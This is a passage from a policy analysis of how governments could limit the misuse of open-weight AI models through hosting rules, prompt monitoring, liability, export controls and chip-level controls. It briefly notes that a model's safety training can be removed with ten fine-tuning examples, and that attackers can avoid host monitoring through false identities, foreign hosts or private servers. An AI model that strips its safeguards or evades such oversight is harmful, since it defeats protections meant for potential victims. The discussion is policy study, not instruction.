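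Undoing a model's safety training would not take much work. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. If a hosting site removed the altered copies of Ergo but kept the original, anyone could alter it again. Removing the original too would deprive honest users of their most trustworthy source, and copies would remain on other people's computers.

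A site can automatically block exact copies of a banned file by comparing checksums, but changing a single weight produces a different checksum. The site would then have to look for files that closely resemble the banned one or wait for reports. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of the US government's 2024 study of open weights, notes that altered versions are hard to monitor unless someone uploads them publicly.

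A large site could handle reports with its existing staff, but a small site run by a university might have nobody to judge them. Researchers who study safeguards publish altered models so that others can repeat their experiments, and they would need a quick way to appeal removals. In the United States, they might also have a constitutional argument. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

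### Identity checks and monitoring by hosts

Lawmakers could require inference hosts to identify their customers and look for attacks in their prompts. They could ask less of a cloud company that only rents out servers, because it normally doesn't see the prompts. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule never took effect, and its reporting duty would have missed attackers who only ran a finished model.

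An identity check would take the pension company perhaps an hour of paperwork. For hosts, much of the cost of these checks is fixed, so it falls hardest on small ones. Suppose the staff and software cost $200,000 a year. A host that sells a trillion tokens a month would have to raise its price by less than 2 cents per million tokens. One that sells 10 billion would have to raise it by $1.67, which would more than double the average price of $1.50 calculated earlier for Ergo. Some small hosts would probably close, leaving customers with fewer suppliers. Lawmakers could exempt small hosts, but attackers would then know to use those hosts. It might be better for one approved company to check customers for many hosts.

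Monitoring is harder because so few customers are attackers. Suppose a million people use hosted models and 100 of them plan attacks. A filter that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and 9,999 honest customers. The host must then either pay people to investigate more than 10,000 accounts or suspend them all. Many of the honest customers flagged would be security staff testing their own systems, so it would help if the host had already verified their jobs.

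Determined attackers can also give false identities. Stout notes that Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A small host would have fewer people looking for such accounts. It could still keep payment records that help the police after an attack, whereas a model on a private server provides no such records.

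### Liability for harmful use

The June 2026 order's instruction to prosecute people who use AI for computer break-ins relies on existing laws against identity fraud, wire fraud and unauthorised computer access, according to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump signs executive order on voluntary AI review process and cybersecurity*. Enforcing these laws places no burden on honest users but does little to deter attackers in countries that will not cooperate.

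Lawmakers can also make companies pay for harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. A firm that puts its own name on a product or substantially modifies it counts as the manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

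Gomes expects the directive to make cloud companies, hosting platforms and sellers of fine-tuning liable for foreseeable harm when their models lack adequate safeguards. That may be too broad, because a court would first have to find the product defective, and a general-purpose model might not be defective just because a criminal used it to break into a computer. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the pension company could not use it to recover its own losses from an attack.

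The directive more clearly covers ordinary failures. If a start-up fine-tunes Qwen and sells it as a medical chatbot, and a patient is harmed by following its advice, the start-up could be liable. Qwen3.8-27B's Apache licence disclaims warranties, so the start-up could not easily pass the cost on to Alibaba. The start-up would need insurance, which might be hard to buy for a new product. In an analysis for the R Street Institute that Gomes cites, Wong proposes broad liability protection for open-source developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools.

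Without similar protection from lawsuits, hosts might drop every model that does well in hacking tests, including those that small security firms use. Lawmakers could protect hosts that check their customers and act promptly on reports of misuse. But if an attacker ran the model privately, the victim would have no inference host to sue.

### What export law can reach after publication

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, "but only at the right chokepoints." Khawam, who worked on export controls and sanctions as a State Department lawyer, opens the article with the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

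For an open-weight model, the possible chokepoints are the file, access through a host, the model's replies and the chips.

The model file is the hardest to control because US export rules generally exclude published software, as Stout explains. Just Security expects export controls on open models to be porous and to damage American influence. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the US government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation.

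**Access through a host** is easier to control in practice, but the law is unsettled. In June the Commerce Department treated access to Anthropic's API as a controlled release. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the department had consistently taken the opposite view of cloud software when customers received no technology or source code. Lawfare reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to settle the matter. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the act would let the department regulate foreigners' remote access to items that export rules already cover.

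Those rules cover advanced chips but generally not published software. The act would therefore apply more clearly to a cloud company that rents chips to a foreign customer than to a host that uses Kimi to answer the customer's questions.

**The model's replies** may also count as exports. Just Security argues that existing law can cover technical information that a model writes, but that it fits badly with services that answer anonymous people worldwide. A small host would struggle to judge whether each reply needed a licence, so it might refuse all foreign customers. A charity in Kenya would then have to find a host outside the United States.

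Chips are probably the best chokepoint because they are physical and few companies make them. But controls on them are better suited to stopping a laboratory that needs thousands of chips than an attacker who needs eight. Gomes reports that in December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. An attacker could also use chips legally in another country, and export controls would not affect an attacker in the United States.

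### Must attackers use a host?

All these measures depend on attackers needing a company that somebody can regulate. The table shows which companies those are.

| Where the attacker runs the model | Who could act | What that company can normally see | How the attacker could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted inference | Host | Account, payment, prompts and replies | Give a false identity or use a host abroad |
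| Rented server | Cloud company | Account, payment and hours of use | Use a stolen account or rent abroad |
| Own server | Chip seller | Buyer and delivery address | Buy second-hand or through a middleman |
| Desktop computer | Download site | Internet address and perhaps an account | Copy the file from someone else |

The largest models do not fit on a desktop, but an attacker could run them on a rented server. Eight chips, rented together at the $24 an hour assumed earlier, would cost about $4,000 a week. A criminal group could easily recover that from one successful extortion. Setting up the server takes some skill, which would stop many beginners, though someone could sell them a ready-made system.

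Attackers can also choose hosting companies in many countries. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips used for AI. A rule for hosting companies would need many of those countries to cooperate. For small organisations in other countries, hosting usually means sending documents abroad.

Smaller models weaken the assumption further. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make it easy to run compressed models such as Qwen3.8-27B at home. A model of that size may not match Kimi K3 at long attacks, but an attacker may not need it to. Writing an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password takes much less ability than breaking into a network of 20 machines.

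Newer small models can also match older, larger ones. In 2022, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, answered about 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Two years later, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored about 69% with 3.8 billion weights. The model size needed for that score had halved roughly every six months.

If hacking ability followed the same pattern, a model with 120 billion weights, which could run on one data-centre chip, would match Kimi K3 a little over two years after K3's release. A model with 27 billion weights would match it after just over three years. These estimates are very rough, because MMLU has short questions, whereas attacks require a model to follow a plan for hours. The model size needed for such long tasks might shrink more slowly, although distillation could speed this up.

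Prices have fallen even faster. Gomes cites Stanford's finding that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Some of the fall came from better chips and competition, so it does not measure how much models shrank. Still, hardware costs will protect potential victims from a given model for only a limited time.

Rules for hosts are therefore most useful soon after the release of a very large model, against people who cannot set up a server. They would also make it harder to use many hosted models at once. But if a model running on a $24-an-hour server could do serious damage, a government that wanted to keep it from capable attackers would have to act before the model was published.

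### Does monitoring defeat the purpose of open weights?

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) lists sensitive data analysis and regulated work among the uses for which open models remain important. If a host has to read prompts to look for attacks, it will also read any sensitive data in them, such as medical certificates.

The strength of the objection depends on where the model runs. An office that uses its own workstation would lose no privacy, and customers of hosted inference already send their documents to another company. A law firm that rents a private server to run a large model could lose the most privacy if the government made cloud companies inspect what customers do on rented servers. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring only identity checks for rented servers and limiting content monitoring to hosted inference.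 Inference hosts could also scan prompts automatically and store only the suspicious ones.

Confidential computing could offer stronger protection. The host runs the model inside a protected part of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed to prevent even the host's staff from reading the data. Before sending a document, the customer's software requests an attestation, a signed record of the running program. The software checks this record against a version of the program that the customer or an independent expert has examined. If the program includes a misuse filter, the customer can see what the filter does with the documents, and the host can show that nobody has switched it off.

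Most of these systems run on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips that large models need. In one test that Gomes cites, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights produced about 26 tokens a second in a protected environment. At that speed, writing 200 letters of 1,000 tokens each would take just over two hours, plus the time to read the claims. The pension company could wait that long, but such a small model might write poor letters. Graphics chips were on average about 12 times as fast as ordinary processors across several model sizes. Gomes cites another study in which data travelled unencrypted between the two kinds of chip, a weakness that Nvidia's newer security features aim to fix.

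Confidentiality also makes false alarms harder to investigate. If the host's staff can't read a flagged prompt, they can't tell an attacker from a security team doing its job. The host could ask the customer to reveal the prompt, and suspend the account if the customer refuses. That would keep most documents confidential most of the time, but a doctor or lawyer might not be allowed to reveal the prompt.

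### Rules inside the chips

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants to build some controls into the hardware. One design, called FlexHEG, would place a chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how people use the chip. The second processor could prove, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing the data or the weights.

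Gomes proposes starting with three rules. Chips would make a signed record of every training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only as registered copies. Chips would also have to report their compliance regularly, and would lose some functions if they missed a report. An isolated server could check its licence offline and renew it from time to time.

The main difficulty is that existing chips would keep working for years without these controls. Gomes compares this to the phase-out of leaded petrol, which also took years but eventually worked. However, an attacker needs only a few old chips to run a published model. The rule about registered copies would work better for weights that a developer has kept secret.

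Like the EU's computing thresholds, which Gomes criticises, the first rule would also miss the brief fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. Gomes also mentions limits on unapproved work. These might catch more, but they would have to be very strict to stop fine-tuning on ten examples, and would then interfere with ordinary research.

Chip controls could also let governments watch or shut down legitimate work. To prevent this, Gomes would require several independent parties to approve any restriction, record every action in a log that outsiders can audit, and make the rules expire unless lawmakers renew them. Small organisations would still have reason to worry, because a chip with a remote switch could stop even a model they had downloaded.

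### Public support as another route to access

Gomes would combine monitored cloud services with subsidies, because people who cannot get an approved service may use one that nobody monitors. In a Gartner survey he cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using banned public AI tools. The survey was about workplace bans, so it is weak evidence about limits on open weights. Still, small firms would probably accept checks more readily if the approved service was cheap and easy to use.

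Most public computing programmes serve researchers. The American NAIRR pilot also accepts some start-ups and small businesses, but they need a federal grant. The EU's AI Factories are open to more companies and let start-ups and small businesses use public supercomputers for free to develop AI. Supercomputers mostly run queued jobs, which suits a start-up that wants to fine-tune a model but not an office that needs a model to draft a letter within a minute.

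Shared public hosting would suit the office better, but there are few examples. When Swiss public institutions released their open model Apertus in September 2025, the non-profit project Public AI gave people access to it using computing power that partners contributed. A small organisation could try the model without buying hardware, but it would need a firmer promise of service before relying on the hosting.

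Public hosting might not save money. If a government rented the $17,500-a-month server described earlier and 240 offices like the pension company shared it to run Ergo, each office's share would be about $73 a month, compared with $57 for the same work through Amazon. A public host would therefore need to offer something else, such as stricter confidentiality or a promise to keep the same model for five years.

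Guidance could reach far more small organisations for the same money, because one test of a model can help everyone who uses it. AISI and CAISI already publish tests of leading open models, though they test mostly for security risks that concern governments. For each popular small model, they could also publish the developer's checksum, safe settings, and test results on hidden instructions and common office tasks. This would meet much of BSA's request for help checking models.

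Some support goes directly to defenders. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) report in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the June executive order's help with defensive tools also extends to state and local authorities. Stout notes that DARPA, the US defence research agency, has also published the security systems that teams built for its AI Cyber Challenge. A skilled volunteer can use those systems to look for flaws in a program, but the pension company would need someone to install them. The AI Factories' expert help goes mainly to companies developing AI, not to offices that only want to use it safely.
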